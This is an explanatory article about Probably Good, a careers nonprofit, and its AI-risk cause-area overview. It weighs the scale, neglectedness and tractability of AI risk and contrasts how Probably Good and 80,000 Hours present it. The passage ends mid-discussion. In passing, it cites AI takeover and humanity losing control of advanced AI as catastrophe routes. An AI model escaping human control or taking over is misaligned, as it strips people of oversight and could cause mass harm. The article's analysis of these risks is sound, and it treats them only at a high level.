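# Probably Good's overview of risks from advanced AI as a cause area

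## Probably Good and its overviews of cause areas

Probably Good is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good through their work. It publishes a career guide, career profiles and introductory articles on global problems, and it runs a job board and a one-to-one advising service. In this field, a "cause area" is a broad problem, such as global health, that people organise their careers and donations around. Probably Good's introductory articles, called cause-area overviews, each cover one such problem and the careers that address it. Their topics include risks from advanced artificial intelligence, pandemics, mental health, economic growth and the treatment of farmed animals.

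Probably Good came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. So did 80,000 Hours, an older and better-known advice organisation named after the rough number of hours in a career. 80,000 Hours has concentrated on AI since 2025, so it presents AI risk as its top priority, while Probably Good covers it in one of a series of overviews.

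### Founding and purpose

The brothers Omer and Sella Nevo announced Probably Good on 6 November 2020 in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Omer Nevo had co-founded and run Neowize, a start-up that Il Makiage later bought. Sella Nevo headed Google's Flood Forecasting Initiative and taught applied ethics and information security at Tel Aviv University. Both had helped found Effective Altruism Israel and had spent several years giving career advice locally.

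The brothers thought 80,000 Hours wrote mostly for people who might work on its own priority problems, which left room for a more general service for everyone else. 80,000 Hours had itself published a post about the gaps it saw in careers advice. The brothers asked it how a new organisation could fill some of those gaps, and spent a few months planning, writing and interviewing experts before they went public. They planned to refer people to 80,000 Hours, or to a specialist such as Animal Advocacy Careers, when that suited their interests better. They also imagined that Probably Good might become a "router" that helps people with their first decisions and then refers them elsewhere.

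An early planning paper by Probably Good is more specific about who lacked advice. 80,000 Hours already served people concerned with existential risk fairly well. (80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* defines an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.) It also served adherents of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. People drawn to global poverty, climate change, mental health or scientific research found much less advice, and it tended to be shallow. A second paper, on Probably Good's short-term plans, adds some evidence of demand. In the previous year, 80,000 Hours had received hundreds more requests for advice than it could handle. It had also stopped updating many of its older career profiles, but people kept looking for and reading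 them despite what the founders called a "scary disclaimer" at the top.

The founders called their approach agnosticism. They thought that recommendations often depend on unresolved questions of philosophy or fact, and that in those cases the adviser should show the reader which assumptions make a career look promising and which do not. They did not intend to be agnostic about well-established evidence or a consensus among the relevant professionals. They listed how to "define and maintain a consistent agnostic worldview" among their open questions. This is a reasonable question to raise, because someone has to decide which causes get an article, and that decision already rests on some view of what matters.

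Their planning paper gives two reasons for covering many causes. The first is moral uncertainty, which means making decisions while accounting for not knowing which moral view is correct. The founders found it plausible that, given this uncertainty, supporting work in all of these areas is "incredibly important". The second is that some readers, they thought, would suit the top-priority careers eventually but not yet, perhaps because they were attached to climate change or unwilling to move abroad, and an easier first step might change their minds over time. Breadth is the goal under the first reason but partly a way to draw readers towards those careers under the second, so Probably Good could publish an overview of AI risk beside one on mental health even if it privately thought AI mattered more.

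The name "Probably Good" prompted a long argument. One forum reader said it sounded like a shrug and suggested a lack of ambition. Another later pointed out that Carlsberg had done very well with a slogan about probably the best beer in the world. The new organisation replied that it worried more about readers trusting its advice too much than too little, because people might act on it with less thought than the decision needed.

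### What it offers now

Probably Good published a rough version of its website in March 2021 and a fuller one that October. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Probably Good*, by July 2022 the organisation had received $300,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Probably Good launches improved website & 1-on-1 advising* (2023), Probably Good announced that its career guide was complete and opened applications for personal advice. It added a section on climate change in November 2023 and a job board in May 2024.

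The organisation changed considerably after receiving a larger grant in late 2024. Probably Good (2026) reported in *We grew ~10x last year* that the Nevo brothers had moved to a new board and that the former head of growth had become executive director. The staff rebuilt the advising programme almost from scratch. Probably Good's *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service* invited people at any career stage, with interests across a range of causes, and by May 2026 the advisers had held more than 500 calls. The newsletter had passed 13,000 subscribers. Headhunting and group workshops, which the advisers had been running in their spare time, were on hold.

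Over the same period of about a year and a half, Probably Good counted more than 85 people it had helped into impactful careers, and more than 190 who had changed their career plans. The first figure is seventeen times that of the previous evaluation period, which implies an earlier total of about five people, so the multiple is large mainly because the base was small. A reader asked how the organisation separates its influence from moves people would have made anyway. Probably Good answered that it asks people how likely the change was without its services, and checks their answers against their notes and the services they used. It called the method "very much a work in progress".

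The job board covers the widest range of causes. Probably Good (2026) reports in *Probably Good's Quick takes* that the board had over 1,600 roles at the end of May 2026, up from about 1,200 in January. Users can filter for "highlighted" roles, whose impact the staff are more confident about. But Probably Good says that it designed the board mainly for people who are considering jobs both inside and outside that subset, because the less certain job will often be the right one for a given person. Impala's *Probably Good Foundation Inc*, a profile in a database of charities, lists the organisation's own cause as "Employment".

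### How people compare cause areas

Open Philanthropy defines a cause as "the field around a particular problem or opportunity". It considers the choice of cause a philanthropist's most important decision, because extra money may achieve far more in some fields than in others. Much the same is true of choosing a career. Effective altruists usually compare causes by how large the problem is (scale), how little anyone is doing about it (neglectedness) and how much extra work would help (tractability).

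For example, Giving What We Can's *Improving biosecurity and pandemic preparedness*, a page from an organisation that encourages giving to effective charities, rates the scale of the problem as extremely large because a bad enough pandemic could kill a sizable fraction of the world's population. It also rates much of the field as neglected. Tractability is a separate question, which depends on whether more work on, say, detecting outbreaks early would lower the danger.

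A stricter version of the framework gives each test a unit, so that they multiply:

- Scale is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent added to the total effort.
- Neglectedness is the per cent that one extra person adds to the total effort.

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done by one extra person. Suppose that 2,000 people work on one problem and 200,000 on another. A newcomer adds 0.05 per cent to the effort in the smaller field, or 0.0005 per cent in the larger. If the problems are equally large and respond equally well to a given percentage increase in effort, the newcomer does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. The multiplication is simple, and nearly all the disagreement is about its inputs. For example, nobody has measured how much of the danger from engineered pathogens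 one more per cent of effort would remove.

Donors and job-seekers also need different information. Giving What We Can's *Choosing a Cause to Support* replaces neglectedness with "need for more funding", which makes sense for a donor. Somebody choosing a career should look at the shortage of people instead, because a field can have plenty of money and still be unable to find staff.

Values affect how people rank causes mostly through their judgments of scale. A longtermist counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, so a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a great deal of present suffering. Someone who gives those generations little or no weight may rank the same problems differently, even if they agree on the facts. One response is worldview diversification, which gives weight or resources to several plausible sets of values and beliefs instead of only the one judged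 best. A foundation can do this by splitting its budget. This is harder for a person with one career, but an adviser who sees hundreds of people can do something similar by spreading them across causes.

Personal fit is how well a particular person is likely to do in a particular kind of work. It can overturn a ranking of causes, because a capable epidemiologist may achieve more against pandemics than as a mediocre researcher on a problem that ranks higher. In an interview that Probably Good published in 2026, Matthew Coleman, who runs the donation platform Giving Multiplier, suggests testing one part of personal fit by asking whether you would want to do the job's actual tasks on a random Tuesday in February, however interesting the subject may be.

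### The AI overview, its title and its date

The earliest dated mention of an AI overview is in *From biosecurity to mental health*, an announcement of 3 April 2025 in which Probably Good presented a batch of new articles. The batch included overviews of biosecurity, mental health and economic growth, an introduction to effective giving, "An Intro to AI Safety", and a separate profile on opportunities in AI safety and governance. AI safety is the attempt to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and AI governance is the work on laws, policies and institutions that steer how companies and states build and use them. Judging by their titles, the AI introduction explains the problem and the profile covers jobs.

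AI comes fourth in the list and does not appear in the announcement's title, but the wording does not rank it above or below its neighbours. The series was still unfinished. An article on broad improvements to society, covering topics such as scientific practices and social values, had turned out to be "quite tricky to get right", and the dated list of Probably Good's posts shows that it was posted on 30 April. A separate overview of farmed animal welfare followed in February 2026, because the cause came up so often on the job board and elsewhere on the site.

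References to the AI overview also use the phrase "mitigating risks from advanced AI", which is not the title of either AI article in the April announcement. None of the forum posts that Probably Good published from July 2022 onwards has the phrase in its title, and none from before April 2025 has a title announcing an AI overview. This is weak evidence against an earlier version, since Probably Good gave its new climate section its own post in 2023. It is even weaker evidence against a later version, because Probably Good announced its farmed animal overview only in a short note and could have retitled an existing page without an announcement. 80,000 Hours also uses the exact phrase to describe its own mission, in a job advertisement on the page for its podcast episode *Luke Muehlhauser on the most important AI safety work nobody is doing*, so the phrase doesn't by itself identify Probably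 Good's overview.

The simplest explanation is that the phrase refers to the April 2025 introduction, under a newer title or in a revised form, but this is a guess, and it could refer to a separate article. Probably Good had an introductory article on AI safety by 3 April 2025. The date of any revision is unknown. The individual authors are also unknown, because the announcement lists none and the organisation posts under its own name.

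On 26 May 2026, Probably Good announced another AI article, which is clearly a different work from its April 2025 introduction. The article deals with problems "alongside the well-known issues surrounding AI safety" and draws on research by Forethought, an organisation that studies how society might handle the arrival of very capable AI. Its subjects include technological progress too fast for anyone to prepare for, the effect of AI on how people form beliefs, the entrenchment of power and values, and the possible sentience of AI systems. In the announcement, Probably Good wrote that AI systems matching or exceeding human intelligence "could very plausibly arrive within the next decade". Such systems are usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. The April 2025 introduction may have put the forecast differently.

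## The arguments for and against prioritising AI risk

In *From biosecurity to mental health*, Probably Good listed its AI introduction and the companion career profile without describing the arguments in either, so the arguments that follow belong to the writers named and are no guide to what the overview contains. The usual case for giving AI risk priority has four premises:

1. AI may soon become transformative, which roughly means changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
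2. A change that large could end in catastrophe.
3. Few people are working to prevent the catastrophe.
4. More work would make it less likely.

The premises about transformation and catastrophe together describe the scale of the problem, and the other two describe its neglectedness and tractability. None of them has to be certain, since a modest chance of enormous harm can justify a good deal of work. But they multiply, so if any one of them is close to zero, the case fails however strong the others are.

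### How soon AI could be transformative

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could squeeze a century of change into a decade. They start from current trends in AI abilities, which could bring AI systems level with people at cognitive work. Total research effort would then depend mainly on how many AI systems companies can run, and this number can grow much faster than the number of human scientists. More research would produce new technologies sooner, and some of those would speed up physical production by automating factories and building work.

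The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* gives arguments on both sides for readers whose main goal is to prevent suffering. The sceptical arguments are that AI has gone through hype cycles before and that many experts doubt today's language models and training methods will lead to AGI. That doubt has weakened because, according to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, the leading companies had only simple chatbots in 2023, and their models can now work on their own and match experts at hacking and programming. Progress should have slowed by now if the methods had been near their limit.

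Another sceptical view is that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread gradually as electricity and the internet did. This view is more convincing, because an institution such as a hospital can take years to change how it works even when the software is ready. But it is less reassuring about some dangers, because people can use AI to attack computer networks before such institutions have adopted it.

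The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is a more direct measure of progress. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites work suggesting that this length has been growing exponentially, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. If the trend continues, much more powerful systems will follow, but we can't tell from it when AGI will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on AI that can do research, and a system that handles long programming tasks might still be poor at choosing which experiments are worth running.

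Long timelines are a weak reason to ignore AI altogether. Even if AGI is 25 years away, it will arrive within the working life of someone who starts a career now. Long timelines would change which work is best, since a student could spend some years building skills first.

### How bad the outcome could be

Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes two main ways AI could lead to disaster: extreme misuse and humanity losing control of advanced AI systems. As examples of misuse, a terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any in nature, or an authoritarian government might stay in power by using it for surveillance and personalised propaganda. Coefficient Giving points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called the risk of catastrophe from AI a global priority comparable to avoiding nuclear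 war. Their agreement is some evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, and these executives benefit when people believe their products are powerful.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss AI takeover, but as one of several "grand challenges" that would arrive close together. Others include highly destructive new technologies, new ways for a small group to concentrate power, and value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations can't change it. Probably Good makes a related argument in its May 2026 article, comparing the development of technology to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are helpful and a few are very dangerous, but we don't know which kind will come out next. Advanced AI might tip the urn upside down, leaving little time to examine one ball before the next arrives.

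Some people expect developers to deal with all this as a normal part of their work. The *List of arguments against working on AI safety* on Issa Rice's wiki calls this "safety by default" and compares it to bridge building, where engineers already work hard on safety because nobody wants a bridge to fall. But bridge builders learned partly from bridges that fell, and learning this way works only when each failure is small enough to recover from.

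80,000 Hours also points out that existing incentives don't necessarily favour work on the most serious risks. A company loses customers when its chatbot gives bad answers, so it has a reason to fix them, but it has less reason to spend money preventing a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

The wiki lists a related hope, that people could build dangerous AI systems but would choose not to, since safe ones are not much harder to build. This would require every capable developer to recognise the danger in time and hold back, including those who suspect a rival won't.

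The forum post *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes and you should be* raises a more general objection to the estimates. It argues that people judge speculative causes by combining common sense with naive cost-effectiveness calculations, a method that has a bad track record and is prone to common biases. Its author chose to donate to the top charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, because their near-term benefits are quite clear, but made an exception for donations that would provide information about impact.

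Estimates of expected deaths from AI depend on probabilities that no existing data can settle. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI in the next few decades and a 5 per cent chance that it then kills everyone. The combined chance is 2.5 per cent, which comes to 200 million expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive, without counting future generations. Somebody who thinks the 5 per cent should be 0.05 per cent will get 2 million. Climate scientists can check their models against past changes in temperature, but there is no record of past AI takeovers to check these estimates against.

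The calculation does rebut one accusation on the wiki's list, that AI safety is a case of "Pascal's mugging". In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so astronomically large that it is supposed to outweigh the tiny chance of the promise being true. A 2.5 per cent risk isn't tiny in that sense, and 200 million isn't astronomically large. The accusation would be fair if the true risk were one in a billion.

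Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who examined the older arguments unusually closely, took a position between the two camps. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes an argument about accidents, in which developers cannot be confident that a very capable system will behave as they want in all circumstances. Garfinkel observed that very little had been written about this argument beyond Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some newer arguments seemed plausible but fragile, and were hard to evaluate because nobody had yet set them out at length. Writers such as MacAskill and Moorhouse have since set out such arguments in more detail, so the lack of detail is now a weaker objection, but the arguments are still fragile because they depend on many uncertain steps.

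How much all this matters also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The wiki lists the objection that a hostile AI might do great damage but couldn't kill everyone. This is important to a longtermist because a few survivors might rebuild and human history could continue. It matters less to somebody concerned with people alive today, for whom 99 per cent of humanity dying is almost as bad as all of it dying.

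### How many people already work on it

In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people were working on the problem. 80,000 Hours now estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI, still far fewer than work on climate change. The newer estimate covers a broader set of problems, which may explain part of the increase, but the field has clearly grown.

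One extra person added about 0.33 per cent to a field of 300, but adds only about 0.033 per cent to a field of 3,000, so neglectedness has fallen tenfold. Under the multiplying version of the framework, a newcomer can do as much good as in 2022 only if the other factors together have risen tenfold, for example because the danger now looks more likely or because researchers have found better things to work on. Some increase is plausible, given how much AI has improved, but it is unclear whether it is tenfold.

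Money has become less scarce as well. 80,000 Hours reports in *Scaling organisations making AI go well* that some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on these problems in the coming years. The organisations are already planning to grow, and at least one AI safety nonprofit intends to go from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. They are trying to keep up with fast-growing AI companies. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their staff roughly five- to tenfold and their revenue more than thirtyfold.

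The biggest shortage at these organisations is of senior people. In two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grant-maker, the organisations had most trouble filling management and operations jobs such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and programme manager. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers, because fewer candidates want the job. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes similarly experienced people: research leads with publications and collaborators, communications leads who have managed large budgets, and policy leads who have worked directly with government.

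80,000 Hours acknowledges that, despite the shortage of staff, experienced professionals sometimes get early, vague rejections for roles that fit their background, often because they haven't shown enough knowledge of AI safety. The two surveys may also overstate the shortage, because they asked employers, who nearly always want more good candidates. So the crowded-field objection is weak for an experienced manager who knows the subject, but considerably stronger for a recent graduate competing for a research post.

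How neglected AI safety is also depends on the kind of work. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, Michael Dickens chose to study policy advocacy over technical safety research, mainly because he considered advocacy much more neglected. A single count for the whole field would hide this difference. Someone who thinks AI safety has enough technical researchers could still find neglected work in the field.

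### Whether more work would help

Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* lists measures that could help. Independent testing and the tracking of computing power would make it harder for a company to secretly start an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-reinforcing improvement in AI. Better security at AI companies would make their models harder to steal. Governments could agree in advance on red lines and build an off-switch for emergencies. Wastewater monitoring, air filtration and faster vaccines would reduce the danger from engineered pandemics, whether or not AI helped design them.

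The list is useful because each measure has a plausible way of working, and some would be worth having even if the arguments about AI turned out to be wrong. It doesn't show how much risk each measure would remove, and several depend on governments or companies agreeing to act. The Center for Reducing Suffering raises the worry that economic and strategic pressures drive technology so strongly that a small group of altruists can't steer it. This objection applies more to a global pause than to air filters. 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* concedes a version of the point. It calls the uncertainties about how best to help "definitely huge" and accepts that a reader might choose another cause because of them.

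Those uncertainties greatly affect the value of a career. Suppose again that AI causes 200 million expected deaths, a made-up figure, and that doubling a field of 3,000 people would cut the risk by a tenth. The new recruits would prevent 20 million expected deaths, or about 6,700 each. If they cut the risk by only a thousandth, each would prevent about 67. If their work raised the risk, it would add to the expected deaths.

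Safety work could raise the risk in several ways. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and progress on it may make misuse easier, because a system that reliably follows instructions will also follow a dictator's. People who join AI companies to make them safer may speed up the technology. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, eleven experts disagreed about whether people worried about AI risk should take jobs that advance AI's abilities. One wished that AI companies would slow down but didn't think such jobs were clearly harmful, partly because they teach useful skills. This expert would probably answer differently if highly confident that advancing AI by a month does much more harm than advancing alignment research by a month does good. Nobody has measured this, though people can avoid the question by working on something like pandemic protection.

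*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, a forum post whose author had spent two years working only in the field, goes much further. One of its two arguments is "complex cluelessness", the idea that an action's long-run effects are so large and unpredictable that nobody can tell whether it does more good than harm. The post's example is Open Philanthropy's early funding of OpenAI, which may have increased the risk of extinction by helping to establish a leading AI company. A commenter asked whether the author thought AI safety was at least slightly more likely to do good than harm, or had no idea. The commenter argued that someone with no idea would have no reason to support a cause over its exact opposite. The author admitted feeling clueless and suggested choosing work with more immediate effects, such as caring for family or local animals, but conceded that even helping a child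 who had fallen off a skateboard might have terrible consequences decades later.

In its strongest form, the argument from cluelessness undermines every attempt to do good, so it can't be a reason to prefer another cause to AI. A more modest version still holds, which is that particular projects can backfire in foreseeable ways, as the OpenAI grant might have done. Anyone choosing a job in AI safety should therefore ask how it could make things worse.

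The post's other argument concerns moral uncertainty. People kill an estimated 100 billion animals a year, most of them in factory farms, and if humanity survives, it might take factory farming to other planets. The author thinks that even a 10 per cent chance of this could make the expected value of preventing extinction unclear or very negative. That conclusion also depends on how much suffering there would be and how good the other 90 per cent of futures are. If the argument is right, it counts equally against preventing extinction from pandemics or nuclear war.

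The objection changes which AI work suits people who mainly want to prevent suffering, but it doesn't follow that they should avoid AI altogether. The Center for Reducing Suffering worries that AI could lock in harmful values or create artificial minds that suffer. It suggests research on artificial suffering, cooperation between AI systems and ways to avoid the worst outcomes.

Even if all four premises are granted, another cause might matter more. The wiki's list calls this "opportunity cost" argument the only one that isn't "totally weak", though its author has no better cause in mind and plans to keep reading. The possibility of a better cause is a reason to do that, but nobody can work on a cause that hasn't been identified. More concrete versions of the argument on the list propose that another danger, such as an engineered pandemic, might arrive first. These versions get weaker as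 AI timelines shorten. Work on AI risk and pandemics also overlaps in practice. For example, building wastewater monitoring for new pathogens counts as work on AI risk in Todd's list and as biosecurity in Probably Good's.

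## How Probably Good and 80,000 Hours present AI risk

Two advisers can accept the same case for working on AI risk and present it very differently. Broadly, 80,000 Hours puts AI at the top of a ranked list and urges people to work on it, while Probably Good explains the problem and leaves readers to weigh it against others. Still, they have more in common than this suggests.

### Probably Good's account of the difference

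EA Forum readers have asked Probably Good several times how it differs from 80,000 Hours, and it gave its fullest answers in 2023 and 2024. In one reply, it wrote that both organisations want to get more people into impactful careers and differ "mostly in emphasis and approach". 80,000 Hours focused more on longtermism, existential risk and AI, while Probably Good wanted to cover many causes. Probably Good therefore tried to give "(relatively) more weight" to worldview diversification, moral uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about the facts and how far to trust the evidence), and so concentrated on "information and tools for making career decisions rather than final conclusions".

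"AI risk is the most pressing problem" is a conclusion in this sense. Comparing causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability is a tool, because readers with different values can use it and get different answers. The distinction is blurry, since an adviser who supplies all the estimates largely determines the conclusion.

In the other reply, Probably Good said the main difference in its approach to advice was that it was "a lot more uncertain about things". This affected its recommendations, its conversations with advisees and the careers it was open to. It also wanted to reach people with a wider range of worldviews, countries and educational backgrounds. But it had not set out to be different from 80,000 Hours, which it called "both an inspiration and a huge help". It thought the field of career advice had room for several teams.

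Probably Good tends to direct people who strongly endorse longtermism to 80,000 Hours, especially if they agree with its top career paths. It explained that it supports those causes too, but that 80,000 Hours has specialised in them more. If many committed longtermists go there instead, a larger share of the readers of Probably Good's AI articles will probably be undecided about AI, and they need an introduction to the problem before anyone urges them to change careers.

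### How 80,000 Hours came to concentrate on AI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, long before it reorganised itself around the subject. In the 2022 profile, Hilton rated AI risk "highest priority" and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10 per cent. He acknowledged that this estimate was very uncertain. Some experts put the risk as low as 0.5 per cent and others much higher than 50 per cent, and 80,000 Hours was "open to either being right". Hilton concluded only that an AI catastrophe "may be the world's most pressing problem".

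80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons for going further in 2025. The staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms around it, so people could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours believed it could help more people do so. The organisation was also short of the writers and researchers it needed to cover AI safety well, which it wanted to do first.

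The new strategy kept the ranking of causes but greatly changed what 80,000 Hours would spend time on. The organization planned to do "little to no investigation" of careers in causes unrelated to AI, and to publish new articles on them only rarely. Staff would judge a proposed project by how much it helped AI go better, so an article on a topic less directly related to AI, such as engineered pandemics, could still qualify.

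80,000 Hours has since become less confident that AGI will arrive very soon. In January 2026 it changed "AGI by 2030" in its announcement to "AGI within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. This forecast is hard to reconcile with *The case for prioritising AI risks*, in which 80,000 Hours calls the next five years crucial because the chance of powerful AI is unusually high until around 2030 and declines afterwards. The new forecast barely weakens the reasons for the 2025 decision, which require AGI to be plausible within a decade or so, but it does weaken the case for switching careers immediately.

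Meanwhile, the claim that AI is the top priority has become firmer. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) describes the existential-scale issues arising from advanced AI as the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin".

### The five-step argument

In February 2026 80,000 Hours published *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by Zershaaneh Qureshi. The argument has five steps:

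1. AI could replace human labour in some of the most economically valuable fields.
2. Replacing that labour could transform society, as farming and industrialisation did.
3. The transformation could be extremely fast, especially if AI systems speed up AI research itself.
4. A fast transformation would create major challenges, including existential risks.
5. Work on those challenges is tractable but neglected.

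The first three steps explain why AI might differ from earlier inventions. Cash machines took over one of a bank teller's tasks, and tellers moved on to others. Qureshi asks readers to imagine a machine that could also manage the bank's IT systems, contribute to its strategy and advise its customers, all more cheaply than people could. The bank would have little reason to keep its staff. Companies could run many copies of such a system, which would speed up research much as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, including research on AI itself.

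At the fourth step, Qureshi names the dangers of uncontrolled AI, concentrated power and new weapons, and adds that humanity might create a large population of digital beings whose welfare matters. For the fifth step, Qureshi cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. 80,000 Hours thinks this is too low, because it includes only people at organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

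Qureshi points out that readers can reject the first three steps and still worry about AI, since somebody could use it to design a biological weapon even if people keep most of their jobs. This makes the argument stronger than a five-step argument would normally be. But a slow transformation would leave more time to adapt, and Qureshi accepts that it would suggest lower risk. Uncertainty about the speed also makes it harder to compare AI risk with problems such as factory farming. The claim that AI is the most pressing problem therefore depends much more on a rapid transformation than the claim that AI is dangerous does.

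### The two presentations compared

80,000 Hours tells readers which problem it thinks is most pressing, while Probably Good makes strong claims about individual causes without ranking them. In February 2026, for example, Probably Good called farmed animal welfare "one of the most important cause areas out there", which doesn't settle whether someone should choose farmed animals or AI. Probably Good's founding idea was to be "more agnostic regarding different cause areas", and this choice depends partly on how much weight the reader gives to animals and to future generations.

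The two organisations describe the arrival of AGI in almost the same way. Qureshi calls it "surprisingly plausible (though far from guaranteed)" within the next decade, and Probably Good's announcement of its May 2026 article says such systems "could very plausibly arrive" in that time. If anything, Probably Good's wording is more confident. But the announcement doesn't estimate the chance of catastrophe, and says only that the less familiar problems "could affect society on a huge scale".

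Hilton gave 80,000 Hours' own guess for this number, 10 per cent, whereas Qureshi later relied on other people's estimates. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5 per cent or more. A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower figures for extinction by 2100. AI experts gave an average of 3 per cent, and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, gave 0.38 per cent. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90 per cent likely by then, so they mostly disagreed about what would happen once it existed. Hilton's figure isn't directly comparable with these because it also includes permanent disempowerment and covers a somewhat longer period.

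Qureshi also mentions a 10 per cent chance, but of a rapid transformation. 80,000 Hours thinks even that chance would be enough to justify preparing for one. This is a threshold for action, not 80,000 Hours' estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

Qureshi answers eleven objections in a section that follows the article's main argument. Most concern whether AI is as powerful or dangerous as the article claims. The last is that another problem might be even bigger, which someone choosing between causes would want to consider first. Qureshi calls it "certainly reasonable" to put something else first, and says it would be arrogant to claim that 80,000 Hours understands the world's problems well enough to be sure of its ranking. But readers reach this only after the summary has described the challenges from AI as "the most pressing problems facing humanity today".

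Probably Good's announcement of its May 2026 article includes no objections, but the announcement is only a few paragraphs long, so this is weak evidence about how its articles treat them. In its forum replies, which are more informative, Probably Good says that uncertainty affects which careers it recommends. If so, some of the doubts that 80,000 Hours answers after making its case would influence Probably Good's advice from the start.

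The two organisations differ most clearly in what they ask readers to do next. In *The case for prioritising AI risks*, 80,000 Hours tells readers that "I think you should consider making this the focus of your career." It adds that people can often find a job in the field after about 100 hours of reading and talking to others, and offers AI vacancies and personal advice. It makes exceptions for people who can't make a large career change now, would suit another problem far better or don't find the arguments convincing, but still encourages "almost everyone interested in impactful careers" to consider AI seriously.

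Probably Good wrote its May 2026 article for readers who might consider working on the problems it describes. The article suggests relevant organisations and ways to get involved. But the announcement ends by inviting readers to look at the other causes Probably Good has covered, whereas Qureshi's article ends with AI jobs and help with entering the field.

This is partly because the organisations want to reach different people. 80,000 Hours aims at English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are "unusually high in ability" and open to thinking impartially about how to help others. It expects a small share of people to have most of the impact in the most important areas, so one very capable recruit might matter more than many mildly interested readers. Probably Good has a wider audience, so its advice also needs to be useful to people who won't work on AI.

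80,000 Hours is also trying to reach a wide public. Its *Half-year update* (2026) announced that Penguin Random House would publish a new edition of the organisation's career guide that May, for sale in ordinary bookshops. The new edition has two added chapters on AI, one about the job market and one about why AI is "the most pressing issue facing society".

### A difference of degree

Probably Good's two replies date from before the 2025 decision, so they probably understate how much the organisations now differ in the causes they cover. However, 80,000 Hours still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among seven "core problems" on its website in April 2026. It keeps its older articles available and still advertises jobs outside AI, although it has raised its standards for listing them. The difference will grow as the older articles go out of date, because 80,000 Hours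 now does little research to replace them.

Both organisations also accept moral uncertainty. 80,000 Hours includes it among the assumptions behind its choice of causes, and says it would change its strategy if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. It considers a range of perspectives and then takes the actions that seem best on balance, whereas Probably Good leaves more of the decision about what to do to the reader.

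Probably Good also does not discourage people from working on AI. It has published the AI career profile listed in *From biosecurity to mental health*, and it says it has collaborated with 80,000 Hours. In a 2025 passage about the causes it would no longer investigate, 80,000 Hours said it was glad Probably Good existed.

Successif has a narrower purpose than Probably Good or 80,000 Hours. According to its listing on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which includes an AI-generated description, it offers free advice to experienced professionals who want to use their expertise to reduce risks from advanced AI. This suits an accountant or civil servant who has already chosen the cause and needs help finding a job in it, but someone still deciding between AI and global health would need to go elsewhere first.

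## Whether career advice should cover many causes or concentrate on AI

Suppose a career advice organization with a small staff decides that one problem is much more urgent than all the others. Every article it publishes on another problem takes time it could have spent on the urgent one. If it gives all the problems equal space, readers may also choose a career without learning which problem it considers most urgent. The case for breadth is that readers differ in their values and abilities, the organization may be wrong about which problem is most urgent, and people who find nothing for them on a narrow website will leave.

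### Honesty and the cost of breadth

80,000 Hours (2025) announced on the EA Forum in March 2025 that it was concentrating on AI, and its staff defended the decision at length in the comments. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, thought it would be harmful if visitors to the website didn't quickly understand how urgent the staff considered AI. Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast team wrote that only about 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 had dealt with AI, which didn't match that urgency. The team planned to raise the share to about 80 per cent. One commenter, calebp, expected the change to help with hiring too, since people who know a lot about AI would rather join an organisation that openly works on it.

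Another commenter, Neel Nanda, called the new approach far more honest than "the mere appearance of openness". A third, Jason, replied that an adviser first has to decide how much to steer people. Some advisers start from the client's goals, and others recruit for a cause. A therapist can have firm opinions and keep most of them out of the session without deceiving anyone. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, asked 80,000 Hours whether it meant to help people do the most good by their own definition or by its own.

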